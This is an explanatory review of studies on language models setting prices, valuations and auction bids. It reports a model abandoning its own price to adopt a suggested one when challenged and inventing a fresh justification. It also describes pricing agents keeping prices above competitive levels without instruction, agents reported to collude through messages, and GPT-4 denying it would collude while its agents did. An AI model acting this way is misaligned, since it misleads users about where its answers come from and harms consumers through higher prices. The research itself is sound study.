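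Three rewordings of the prompt had little effect on Gemini's valuations, more on GPT-4o's and most on Llama's, and some of Llama's valuations became negative. Llama 3.3 70B was also among the least consistent models in Ford and colleagues' audit, which used a quite different method. Stating the prices in US dollars or using a higher temperature made little difference in most cases.

The length of a feature's description had a much larger effect. All three models valued club access about half as much when the prompt left out the original explanation that it included breakfast and evening cocktails. When the description of the harbour view also mentioned sunsets and famous people's boats, the view's value almost doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two models. Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this by writing longer descriptions. But the result is not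 clear evidence of inconsistency, because the longer descriptions contain more information, and a person would also pay more for club access after learning that it includes breakfast.

Information about the user should change a valuation, but some of the changes were absurdly large. When the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's choices implied a willingness to pay HK$92,562 a night for club access. The figure is so high because it is calculated by dividing by the weight of price in those choices, which was close to zero. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. Three examples in which the user had previously picked the more expensive room multiplied the value of club access by between six and ten.

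### Suggested prices and "Are you sure?"

People who ask a model for a price often already have a figure in mind, and mentioning it can change the answer. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef collected more than 350,000 price recommendations for one product, a premium T-shirt. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, two of the smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI, received a brief listing the unit cost ($12), the target profit margin and competitors' prices. When no price was suggested, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT $56.97, with a standard deviation of about $5 across 1,000 runs for each model.

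In one version of the experiment, the first prompt included a suggested price and its source, which ranged from an intern to the consulting firm McKinsey. In the other, the model gave its own price first. The researchers then asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and stated the suggested price and its source. If the model didn't adopt the suggestion, they repeated it up to four more times, more forcefully each time.

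The table averages over all seven sources. The two models received slightly different suggestions because the researchers set the moderate ones in proportion to each model's usual price. The "shift" is the change in the average recommendation when the first prompt included the suggestion. The "adopted" columns show how often the model switched to exactly the suggested price after one challenge and by the end.

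| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Claude: shift | Claude: adopted | GPT: shift | GPT: adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | −$0.91 | 0%, then 13% | −$5.26 | 0%, then 0% |
| $30 / $26 | −$4.35 | 84%, then 99.5% | −$8.30 | 0%, then 4% |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 | 99.6%, then 100% | −$4.51 | 26%, then 69% |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | 98%, then 100% | +$11.42 | 32%, then 68% |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | 64%, then 99% | +$17.76 | 1%, then 11% |
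| $160 / $160 | +$5.20 | 13%, then 83% | +$12.74 | 0%, then 0% |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | +$0.48 | 0%, then 0% | +$5.55 | 0%, then 0% |

Some of this is reasonable. A consultant may know something that isn't in the brief, so a good adviser would give a consultant's suggestion some weight, and an intern's less. Claude did roughly that, lowering its average by $7.92 when a suggestion of $52 came from McKinsey and by $2.66 when it came from an intern. Both models also gave little weight to the $1,000 suggestion, although it still added more than $5 to GPT's average.

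The effect of timing is harder to defend. When McKinsey's $78 was in the first prompt, Claude recommended exactly that price in about 30% of runs. When the same suggestion came later, as a challenge to Claude's first answer, it did so in 99.8% of runs. The facts about the T-shirt were the same in both cases, and the challenge added only Claude's earlier answer and a hint of doubt. In one exchange, Claude first recommended $48 as a competitive launch price. After hearing that an intern had suggested $160, it switched to $160 and wrote a new justification that placed the T-shirt in the luxury range. Someone who saw only the final answer could not tell that the price came from the intern.

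GPT changed its price less when challenged, but its average rose by about $6 to $63 when an intern suggested $58, almost exactly its usual price. The increase took the average past $58, so GPT wasn't simply moving towards the suggested price.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef say that asking "Are you sure?" is often enough to overturn Claude's answer. But every challenge in their experiment also stated a price and a source, so the effect of the question alone is unknown. They tested Gemini 3 Flash in the first version of the experiment but left it out of the main analysis because its answers were somewhat incoherent and responded little or not at all to suggestions, so the results don't apply to every model. Giving the models vaguer or less complete financial information did not make them more resistant to suggestions.

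### Six tests of rational choice

In June 2026, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested twelve models on a simpler task that makes position effects easier to isolate. The models chose between investment portfolios described only by their expected return and their standard deviation, a measure of risk. Each model had to reply with a single letter, so it could not reason first. The study scores the choices on six indices, each from 0 to 1.

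| Index | What a perfect score requires | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The reply is always one of the listed letters | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | The model favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, the model passes through indifference | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | A model that favours A over B and B over C also favours A over C | 0.857 | 1.000 |
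| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely to be chosen | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Independence | Adding a clearly worse third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but its own results include a score of 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

The models did badly on the last two indices, reflexivity and independence. Reflexivity is 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)), where P is the probability of each letter, so a score of zero means that the model always picks the same letter when the portfolios are identical. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite all scored 0.000. The independence index is 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log odds between two options caused by an irrelevant third option. Gemma 4's average score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor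 of about 15, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet's score of 0.503 corresponds to a factor of three.

The researchers point out that a preference for one letter does no harm when the portfolios are identical. It could lead a model to choose the worse one when they are merely similar, if the position effect outweighs a small real difference. The high transitivity scores also depend on the researchers having asked each question in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels the position effect. A commercial system that asks only once doesn't have this correction.

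Position effects don't seem permanent. After the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B further to have a chosen attitude to risk, its reflexivity score rose from 0.836 to about 0.99.

As in Ford and colleagues' audit, the models usually ranked the options in the same order, but the strength of their preferences changed with the form of the question. A price or bid depends directly on that strength, so it is more likely to be affected than a choice between two very different options.

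### When models agree with each other

More encouragingly, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* that different models give consistent valuations of the same bundles of goods when they work from the same description of a bidder. They study auctions in which people bid on bundles, and use language models to play the bidders. Each simulated bidder has a short written description, such as that of Carlos, who shops at a farmers' market, only likes red fruit and has a budget of $7.

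Two models can agree with each other even when each is inconsistent. For example, both could give the same conflicting answers about the invented hotel rooms, and each model's valuations would still be inconsistent by $25. The simulated bidders in these auctions state what a bundle is worth to them and whether they would prefer a different bundle at the current prices. Comparing these two answers from the same bidder would be a closer test of self-consistency, because under quasi-linear utility the second should follow from the first.

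The descriptions may also make agreement easier. Carlos's description leaves little room for interpretation, since a banana is worth nothing to him and no bundle can be worth more than $7 in practice. But the customers in Ford and colleagues' audit say things like "I would pay somewhat more for a clearly better-rated hotel", so the model has to put a dollar amount on "somewhat".

Monotone valuations, in which a larger bundle is never worth less than a smaller one inside it, are also not strong evidence of consistency. The bidding format in Huang and colleagues' auctions guarantees monotonicity, because it gives each bundle the value of the most valuable listed bundle it contains. The portfolio experiments used a different kind of monotonicity, and every model had a perfect score on it, including those that scored zero for reflexivity.

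### Are people any more consistent?

A company that lets a model make decisions an employee used to make needs to know whether the model is less consistent than the employee. Ford and colleagues summarise the psychological research on how consistent people's preferences are. Tversky showed in 1969 that people sometimes make circular choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Later work found that this happens mostly between options of nearly equal worth. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober concluded that serious inconsistencies of this kind are rare once the analysis allows for random variation in people's answers.

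The models resemble people in this respect, since they also made few circular choices in the portfolio experiments. But the psychological studies are about how people rank options, while the largest failures in the audit are about amounts of money.

Direct comparisons between people and models exist for other tasks. Reusens and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2023), who found that ChatGPT made more coherent decisions about spending a budget than human subjects did. In Reusens and colleagues' own comparison with hotel guests, models valued club access more than people did and a harbour view less, which is a difference in taste or accuracy rather than consistency.

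The missing study, which Ford and colleagues propose, would put the same item queries and offer-pair queries to people and to models. They also propose having the participants write the descriptions that the models work from, so that the study could show which kind of query better reflects what the participants want. Testing people would be harder than auditing models, because people remember their earlier answers and may try to match them, while each model call has no memory of earlier ones. Asking 15 different people once each would avoid that problem, but it would mix differences in taste with inconsistency.

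## Prices set by language models

A seller loses money when a price is too high, because some customers don't buy, and when it is too low, because customers would have paid more. The loss depends on the size of the error and on whether buyers can spot the prices that are too low and buy only at those. Another risk is that language models used by competing sellers can keep prices high without any instruction to do so.

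### What a wrong price costs

In this invented example, a shop buys lamps for $60 each, and 140 − p people will buy one at price p. The shop's profit is (p − 60)(140 − p), which is highest at a price of $100. At that price it sells 40 lamps and makes $40 on each, or $1,600 in total. If the price is wrong by e dollars, the profit is

(40 + e)(40 − e) = 1,600 − e².

A pricing error of e dollars therefore reduces profit by e² dollars, whether the price is too high or too low. An error of $10 costs $100, or 6% of the profit, and an error of $20 costs $400, or 25%. Real demand is rarely this simple, but small errors cost little in most markets because profit changes very little near its peak.

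The shop can reduce the damage from the model's errors by asking it to estimate the most that anyone would pay for a lamp, then setting the price halfway between that estimate and the lamp's cost. An error of $20 in the estimate then moves the price by only $10, instead of the full $20 if the software charged the model's figure directly.

Ford and colleagues' audit measured inconsistency rather than distance from the best price, but its figures give a sense of how much pricing errors could cost. An error of 4% in the price of the lamp, about the average miss for flights, would reduce the profit by 1%. An error of 20%, close to the smallest miss for hotel rooms, would reduce it by a quarter. If the price were too low by 45%, the largest miss for hotel rooms, the shop would lose money on every lamp.

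### Buyers choose the low prices

The lamp shop has no competitors, so its customers can't compare prices. In a second invented example, many sellers offer the same used phone for $100, and buyers know this. One shop asks a language model to price each phone, and the model's prices follow a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $10. Buyers come to this shop only when its price is below $100, so about half its phones sell, at an average of 100 − 10 × √(2/π), or about $92. An auditor who averaged all the shop's quotes would miss the problem, because the quotes for unsold phones bring the average back up to $100.

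The table shows the effect of different amounts of scatter if each phone costs the shop $90. The average quote is $100 in every row.

| Standard deviation of quotes | Average sale | Average profit per sale | Sales below cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $98 | $8 | 0% |
| $5 | $96 | $6 | 5% |
| $10 | $92 | $2 | 32% |
| $20 | $84 | −$6 | 62% |

Raising every price doesn't help much. If the shop's quotes have a standard deviation of $10 and it can return unsold phones, its best average quote is about $103. This earns about $1.15 per phone quoted, compared with $1.01 at an average of $100. A shop without errors could charge just under $100 and earn almost $10 per phone.

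The losses grow if a customer can ask for the price repeatedly and the software treats each request separately. The lowest of five quotes averages about $88, which is below cost, and the lowest of 20 averages about $81. This takes less skill than running a money pump, since the customer only has to keep asking and buy once. Rewording the request may lower the price further, because some of the model's errors depend on the wording. A shop that bargains through a language model is especially exposed, because bargaining normally involves repeated requests. The shop needs to store the first quote for each item and bargain from that price.

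### Different prices for similar customers

The same scatter can lead a shop to charge two customers different prices for the same thing. If the shop asked the model for a new price for each customer, and the answers varied as much as Cohen and Hage-Youssef's T-shirt prices, two customers would see prices about $5.60 apart on average, assuming the prices follow a bell curve. The shop can avoid this by calculating one price and showing it to everyone until the next update.

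A company can't store one price and use it for every customer if the prompt includes the customer's own words. Two people who want the same room could then pay different prices because one of them described it at greater length or mentioned a figure first. Someone whose way of writing leads the model to a higher price may pay more on every purchase, and the company wouldn't notice unless it compared customers who differed only in how they wrote.

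Sellers also charge different prices on purpose, for example by offering student discounts, because some customers will pay more than others. Accidental differences don't benefit the seller in this way. If the lamp shop's prices varied randomly around $100 with a standard deviation of $10, its expected profit would fall by $100. Buyers as a group would gain about $50, because more of them buy when the price is low, but the gain would go to those who happened to get low quotes.

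### Language models running a vending business

A real shop also has to decide what to stock and when to reorder it. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put each of five language models in charge of a simulated business with 20 vending machines for 180 days. Each model started with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. It chose which products to sell, set prices for each machine, ordered stock about three days ahead and paid 35 yuan a day for each machine it sent staff to.

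The researchers based the simulated customers on six months of sales records from 99 real machines. However, they chose the customers' price sensitivity themselves, so the pricing results depend partly on that assumption.

They compared the models with a conventional program that restocks by formula and adjusts prices through small trials of their effect on gross profit. The table shows each program's final assets (cash plus unexpired stock at cost) and its pricing regret, which is the gross profit a machine is expected to miss because its prices are not the best for the stock it holds.

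| Program | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Pricing regret (yuan per machine per day) | Shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 30.18 | 89% |
| Conventional program | 211 | 4.32 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 2.45 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 4.22 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 1.32 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 3.29 | 42% |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the conventional program, but it had by far the largest pricing regret. Its regret totaled about 109,000 yuan over 20 machines and 180 days, more than a third of its final assets. Better prices would not simply have added this amount to its assets, because they would also have changed how quickly its stock ran out. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest regret, but its shelves were completely empty on a quarter of machine-days, so it had fewer chances to misprice products.

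A company that tested only pricing would have chosen Claude, which finished second from last. Good overall profits also don't show that a model sets good prices. Shi and colleagues ran each model three times in a single simulated world, so the order of the weaker models could easily change.

The models also showed little sign of learning from experience. Assets grew more slowly near the end than near the start in 13 of the 15 runs, although seasonal changes may explain part of this. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to restock four machines with more units than the warehouse held and corrected the mistake the same day. Five days later, it made the same four requests.

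### Two sellers with the same kind of agent

When a seller has a competitor, its best price also depends on what the competitor will charge next. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer studied a simulated market with two sellers, each with its own language-model agent.

The two products are similar but not identical, so the cheaper one wins most of the customers without winning them all. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller's sales are

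q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

The final 1 represents customers who buy neither product. Each unit costs the seller $1.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. The competitive price is $1.47. If both sellers charge it, neither can earn more in that period by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is $1.92, which maximizes the sellers' combined profit if both charge it. Economists call a price supracompetitive if it is above the competitive price.

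The formula shows why high prices are tempting but hard to maintain:

| Prices | First seller's profit per period | Second seller's profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| First charges $1.66, second $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

When both sellers charge the monopoly price, one can gain about $7 by undercutting the other for one period. If the other responds by returning to the competitive price, both then earn about $11 less per period than they did at the monopoly price. One period at the competitive price would more than cancel the gain, so a seller that expected this response would have reason not to undercut.

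Fish and colleagues gave each agent its cost, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. The prompt left out the demand formula and the fact that the competitor was also a computer program. The agents could not message each other. Each run lasted 300 periods, and the reported prices are averages over the last 50. In some runs, all money amounts were 3.2 or 10 times larger, and the figures here are converted back to the original scale.

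The main experiment used GPT-4. In trials with a single seller, GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three runs, while the four other models tested never did.

The researchers compared two sets of instructions. Both told the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore many strategies. One, the profit wording, added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other, the undercutting wording, encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

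Each wording had 21 runs, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The undercutting wording led to an average price of $1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The profit wording led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to combined profits close to the monopoly level.

GPT-4 is an old model, so Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the profit wording in February 2026, using GPT-5.2. The average price was $1.79 and the median $1.72, both still well above the competitive price.

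Prices also stayed high when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other, and when the prompt included an instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones. In theory, this last instruction should lower prices, because an impatient seller has less reason to give up a quick gain. But the average price barely changed, falling from $1.689 to $1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars in their plans more often than before.

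### Do the agents avoid price wars?

The agents' written plans suggest that avoiding price wars was a reason for the high prices. Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences about price wars in the plans, and 221 of them were closer in meaning to avoiding a war than to starting one. But those 239 were a small fraction of the more than 88,000 sentences in the plans, and what a model writes may not determine the price it sets.

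The researchers therefore tested whether this kind of text changes prices. They returned to the early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with one sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the model set the price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by an average of $0.039. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by $0.038. Both replacements erased the agent's other notes, so the erasure alone could not explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

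This is good evidence that text about price wars affects prices. However, each trial measured the effect of one sentence on one price, so the results aren't evidence that such text accounts for most of the $0.45 difference between the competitive and monopoly prices.

Fish and colleagues also looked for signs that agents punish price cuts. They estimated how an agent's price depends on both sellers' previous prices. With the profit wording, when one seller cut its price by ten cents, the other then cut its price by about one cent. The estimates imply that if the first cut were permanent, the second seller's price would eventually fall by about two cents. The response was weaker with the undercutting wording.

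A response this small would not deter a seller that tried a large price cut. If one seller cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66 and the other gradually followed to about $1.87, the first would still earn about $39 per period under the demand formula, compared with $34 before the cut. The estimates come mainly from small price changes, so the agents might respond more strongly to a large cut. If they do not, the high prices last only because neither agent makes a large cut and keeps it, and a more persistent competitor could profit by undercutting them.

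Agents can also weaken competition by avoiding each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had pairs of agents decide how much of two products to make, with prices falling as total output rose. Several older models, including GPT-4.1, often ended up with one firm making each product. In one run, consumers' benefit was 73% of its competitive level. Some specialisation was efficient, because each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50. But the agents also divided the market in a run where the costs were $49 and $50.

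### What information the agents receive

Bichler and colleagues tested agents in a more competitive market, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Each unit costs the seller $0.10, customers will pay up to $0.36, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the customers equally. Prices move in steps of $0.013. If two sellers both charge k steps above cost, each earns an average of k/2 steps per customer, while a seller that undercuts by one step earns k − 1. Undercutting is more profitable whenever k is greater than 2, so competition should push prices down to $0.126 or less.

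The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash in the two deployment configurations described earlier. When the agents set a single price each period from the raw price history, consumers kept 15% of the available surplus (the gap between what they would pay and what the goods cost), which implies an average price of about $0.32. When the agents returned probabilities based on summaries of their own results, consumers kept 95%, which implies an average price of about $0.11.

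Bichler and colleagues found that asking agents for probabilities did not by itself make them compete. The experiments used a market like the one in Fish and colleagues' study, starting with the first configuration and changing one feature at a time. Agents that returned probabilities but still saw the raw history kept prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the competitor's price, or replacing the raw history with a summary, roughly halved the excess over the competitive price. All the changes together cut it to 13% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Each configuration had only five runs, and some results varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

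The agents' notes changed in the same way. 96% to 99% of notes discussed the competitor when agents saw the raw history and the competitor's prices, compared with 3% to 6% when they saw only summaries of their own results. The researchers could imitate the second group's behaviour with a simple rule. It keeps most of the previous probabilities, favours recently profitable prices, and penalises only prices above the most frequently used price, which pulls prices down.

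Hiding the competitor's prices is still not a dependable remedy. In one run, an agent with the raw history competed against an agent that used summaries, and both could see each other's prices. Over the last 100 periods, the first agent always charged the maximum of $0.36. The second charged the same price two-thirds of the time and one step less otherwise, and it earned 66% of the profit.

When the second agent could not see the first agent's price, the average fell only to $0.26, because the second agent's own sales showed that high prices worked. The first agent repeatedly returned to a high price and occasionally cut it to win back customers. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest".

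Adding sellers didn't reliably lower prices either. Three agents that each set a single price ended at an average of $0.26, while four settled at the maximum of $0.36. Markets with three agents in a mixture of configurations ended close to the competitive price. Each market was run only once, so the results can't show how prices depend on the number of sellers.

Companies may have a reason to adopt language-model agents even when those agents keep prices low. Most of the conventional learning programs that Bichler and colleagues tested eventually reached competitive prices, but those that learn only from their own results took between 100,000 and 10 million periods. In 2,000 periods, a language-model agent that used summaries earned 71% to 72% of the total profit against four such programs, mainly by undercutting them. Consumers kept 72% to 84% of the surplus in these markets.

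### How easily high prices break down

High prices often don't last when a competitor learns quickly from all the available information. Bichler and colleagues matched an agent that sets a single price from the raw history against a conventional program that calculates what every possible price would have earned. The program charged one or two price steps less than the agent and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the agent stopped charging a high price, and both sellers' prices fell to about $0.19, much lower than before but still above the competitive range.

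The results also depend on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting wording, the average price was below the competitive price. The wording therefore also affected prices in a second company's model, but the undercutting wording did not lead to high prices as it had in the original experiment.

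Garra then tested three ways to lower prices:

- **A warning.** The prompt told the agents that someone was monitoring the market.
- **A hidden penalty.** The software reduced the profit it reported to an agent when prices stayed above the competitive level. The reduction was the chance of detection multiplied by the agent's accumulated overcharge. The agents saw the lower profit but not the rule behind it.
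- **A third seller.** This seller drew its prices at random from around $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers.

The table shows average prices over the last 50 periods.

| Treatment | Profit wording | Undercutting wording | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 |
| Hidden penalty | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 |
| Third seller | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.38 |

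The warning removed more than half of the excess under the profit wording, and the penalty removed most of it. Under the undercutting wording, prices were already below the competitive level, and they were slightly higher after both measures. Each figure comes from only seven runs of one model, so differences of a few cents may be due to chance. Garra reports that the gap between the wordings was no longer statistically significant after any of the three measures. With so few runs, this is weak evidence that the gap disappeared, and a gap of 13 cents remained after the warning.

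The more effective measures would also be harder to apply outside a simulation. Calculating the penalty requires the competitive and monopoly prices, which an authority would rarely know for a real product. The third seller takes customers from the other two, so part of its effect is ordinary competition. A regulator also can't easily create a new seller in every market. Bichler and colleagues suggest that online marketplaces could give pricing agents delayed or summarised data instead of raw price histories, but their results show that this would not always work.

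All these experiments used simulated markets, most with two sellers offering one product each. Real sellers have limited stock, many products and customers who search for alternatives. Fish and colleagues cite press reports that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Their use doesn't show that a language model sets fares by itself, or that the tools have raised fares.

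### When a sentence changes the price

In Garra's experiment without countermeasures, the average price was 24% higher with the profit wording than with the undercutting wording, even though the product, its cost and the customers were the same. Most shop owners would probably consider either wording harmless.

Unlike the profit wording, the undercutting wording states that lower prices usually sell more. To check whether this explained the difference in prices, Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 agents with each wording whether pricing below a competitor typically leads to more sales. Both answered correctly in all 20 trials. The model could therefore already state the fact in the extra sentence, yet adding the sentence still changed the price.

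The wording of a fixed instruction can change the prices a model sets, just as the form of a question can change its valuations. The instruction can do more damage because it is part of every request, so it can push all of a shop's prices in the same direction, and averaging repeated answers will not remove the effect. Owners may also change the wording for reasons unrelated to price, such as shortening the prompt.

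Testing a prompt on past data may not show which wording is better, because that depends on the competitor's wording. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, when both sellers used the same prompt, their combined profit was higher if the prompt emphasized profit than if it mentioned undercutting. When the sellers used different prompts, the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting earned more.

This risk could be larger if competing shops use the same supplier's software, because one edit to its standard prompt could change all their prices at once. Fish and colleagues note that online stores for ready-made chatbots already offer pricing assistants, so competitors could give their models identical instructions without knowing it.

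### High prices without an agreement

Researchers often describe these results as "algorithmic collusion". Fish and colleagues use the term broadly, for supracompetitive outcomes that learning algorithms produce without anyone designing them to. Competition law generally defines collusion more narrowly, as an agreement between firms to fix prices or divide a market. Two petrol stations that watch each other's signs and independently keep their prices high may harm drivers without agreeing to anything. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

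In the pricing experiments, nobody told the agents to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices. A business owner could use such an agent in good faith and still charge more than the competitive price. Asking the model beforehand would not help. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, it answered no, although GPT-4 agents kept prices high in their experiment. They also quote the economist Timo Klein, who warned in 2020 that such cases may be very difficult to prosecute because a company may not know what strategy its algorithm has learned.

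A company can still come under suspicion without an explicit agreement. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Messages about prices between two companies' agents would look much more like an agreement than parallel prices do. Fish and colleagues also cite the law firm Winston & Strawn, which considers it a warning sign when a company adopts pricing software on the understanding that competitors will use it too and that it will help to stabilise prices.

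Regulators may also expect a company to understand its own software. In a May 2026 speech, Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." An agent's saved notes could help the company explain its prices, but they could also contain repeated advice to avoid undercutting a competitor. The notes are not conclusive either way, because a model's stated reasons may not be the real cause of its prices.

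Average prices have a similar weakness as evidence. The same average can result from two sellers holding a steady high price, from the anchor-and-harvest pattern, or from one seller regularly undercutting the other. Bichler and colleagues therefore argue that regulators and marketplaces need the full sequence of prices in individual transactions.

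## Bids in auctions

In an auction, buyers submit bids, and a fixed rule determines who gets the item and what the winner pays. A bidding program has to estimate the item's value and then choose a bid based on that estimate. A language model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other, but several of the main experiments test only the choice of bid.

### First-price and second-price auctions

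In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bid wins. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

Suppose an item is worth $60 to a bidder. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest rival bid, so the bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Winning is profitable if the highest rival bid is below $60 and unprofitable if it is above, so the bidder should bid exactly $60, whatever the others do.

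In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a bidder that values an item at $60 must bid less than $60 to make a profit. Economists call this bid shading. A lower bid earns more if it wins, but it wins less often. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, a bid of b dollars wins with probability b/100. The average profit is then (60 − b) × b/100, which is highest at a bid of $30.

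The right amount of shading depends on the number of rivals. If n bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere from zero to the same maximum, there is an equilibrium in which each bids (n − 1)/n of its value, or two-thirds with three bidders and nine-tenths with ten. In an equilibrium, no bidder can gain by changing only its own bid.

These rules apply to private values, which don't depend on what the other bidders know, such as the value of a hotel room to the traveller who will stay in it. A pallet of returned phones bought for resale has a common value, because it will bring in about the same amount whoever buys it. Nobody knows that amount in advance, so the other bidders' estimates contain useful information. Many items, such as houses, have both private and common value.

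### What a wrong valuation costs

Suppose the same invented bidder enters a second-price auction with a private value of $60, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. A language model estimates the value at $70, and the software bids that amount. The error matters only if the highest rival bid is between $60 and $70, which happens 10% of the time. The bidder then pays $65 on average for an item worth $60. The error therefore costs an average of 10% of $5, or $0.50. An estimate of $50 costs the same, because the bidder misses purchases that would have earned $5 on average.

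An error of e dollars costs the bidder (e/100) × (e/2) = e²/200 dollars. The bidder's average profit without error is $18, so a $10 error reduces that profit by less than 3%.

In a first-price auction against the same rivals, a bidder that correctly bids half its estimate would bid $35 instead of $30. The error costs only $0.25, but the profit without it is also half as large, at $9, so the percentage loss is the same. A bidder that knows its value exactly but bids that full value loses the whole $9.

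Errors in estimating value are much more expensive when rivals' bids are close to the bidder's true value. If an item is worth $60 to a bidder in a second-price auction, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $50 and $70, the bidder's average profit without an error is $2.50. A bidder that overestimates the value by $10 wins every time, pays $60 on average and so makes no profit on average.

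In *LaMP-Val*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated a crowded market in which 20 bidders competed for 500 items in second-price auctions, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Random valuation errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced profit by 9.6%, and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 turned it into a loss. With 20 bidders, the highest value is on average only about 0.05 above the next, so an error of 0.1 is twice the winner's usual margin. The study gives one result for each error size and no confidence intervals, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

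In the same study, GPT-4 estimated buyers' valuations from product descriptions and reviews with an average error of $2,203, compared with $536 for a small model trained for the task. GPT-4 and three other general-purpose models, all now old, tended to undervalue items and often gave a value of zero.

Some of those $0 valuations may be more accurate than they look, because the study treats market prices as buyers' valuations. In one test case, a dissatisfied owner was sending a washing machine to landfill. GPT-4 valued the machine at $0, while the trained model valued it at $1,000. The owner would probably pay closer to $0 than $1,000 for another one, but $0 is a large error when measured against the market price.

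### The winner's curse

When an item has a common value, bidders can lose money even if their estimates are right on average. Suppose five companies bid for a pallet of phones that will resell for $1,000. Their estimates average $1,000, with independent errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of $100. The highest of the five estimates will be about $116 too high on average. If every company bids its estimate in a first-price auction, the winner pays about $1,116 for goods worth $1,000. The winner's curse is this tendency for the winning bidder to be the one that overestimated the item most.

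Under the second-price rule, the winner pays the second-highest estimate, which reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. The table also shows the effects of more bidders and of errors that are partly the same for everyone.

| Bidders | Correlation between errors | Highest estimate is too high by | Second-highest is too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $116 | $50 |
| 10 | 0 | $154 | $100 |
| 5 | 0.75 | $58 | $25 |
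| 10 | 0.75 | $77 | $50 |

In a first-price auction, five bidders whose estimates have independent errors would each have to bid $116 below their estimates to break even, and ten would each have to bid $154 below. More competition therefore requires larger reductions in this case, but smaller ones when values are private. A program that applies the private-value rule to goods for resale will adjust its bids in the wrong direction as rivals join.

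Averaging a model's repeated replies reduces only sampling noise, so it gives limited protection against the winner's curse. Suppose the $100 standard deviation combines a persistent error of $80 with sampling noise of $60 (80² + 60² = 100²). Averaging 16 replies for each estimate then leaves the highest of five estimates about $95 too high, instead of $116.

Even when values are private, a bidder is more likely to win if it overestimates the item's value, but the effect can be small. Suppose an item is worth $60 to a bidder, the bidder's estimates of that value have a standard deviation of $10, and rival bids are spread evenly from $0 to $100. The estimates behind its winning bids are then only about $1.70 too high on average.

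### Bidders that use the same model

Competing bidders who send similar questions to the same language model are likely to make similar errors. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.75 between their errors, three-quarters of the variance is common to all bidders. The remaining part has a standard deviation of $50, half what it would be if the errors were independent. Only this part determines who wins, so the average winner's curse also halves, from $116 to $58.

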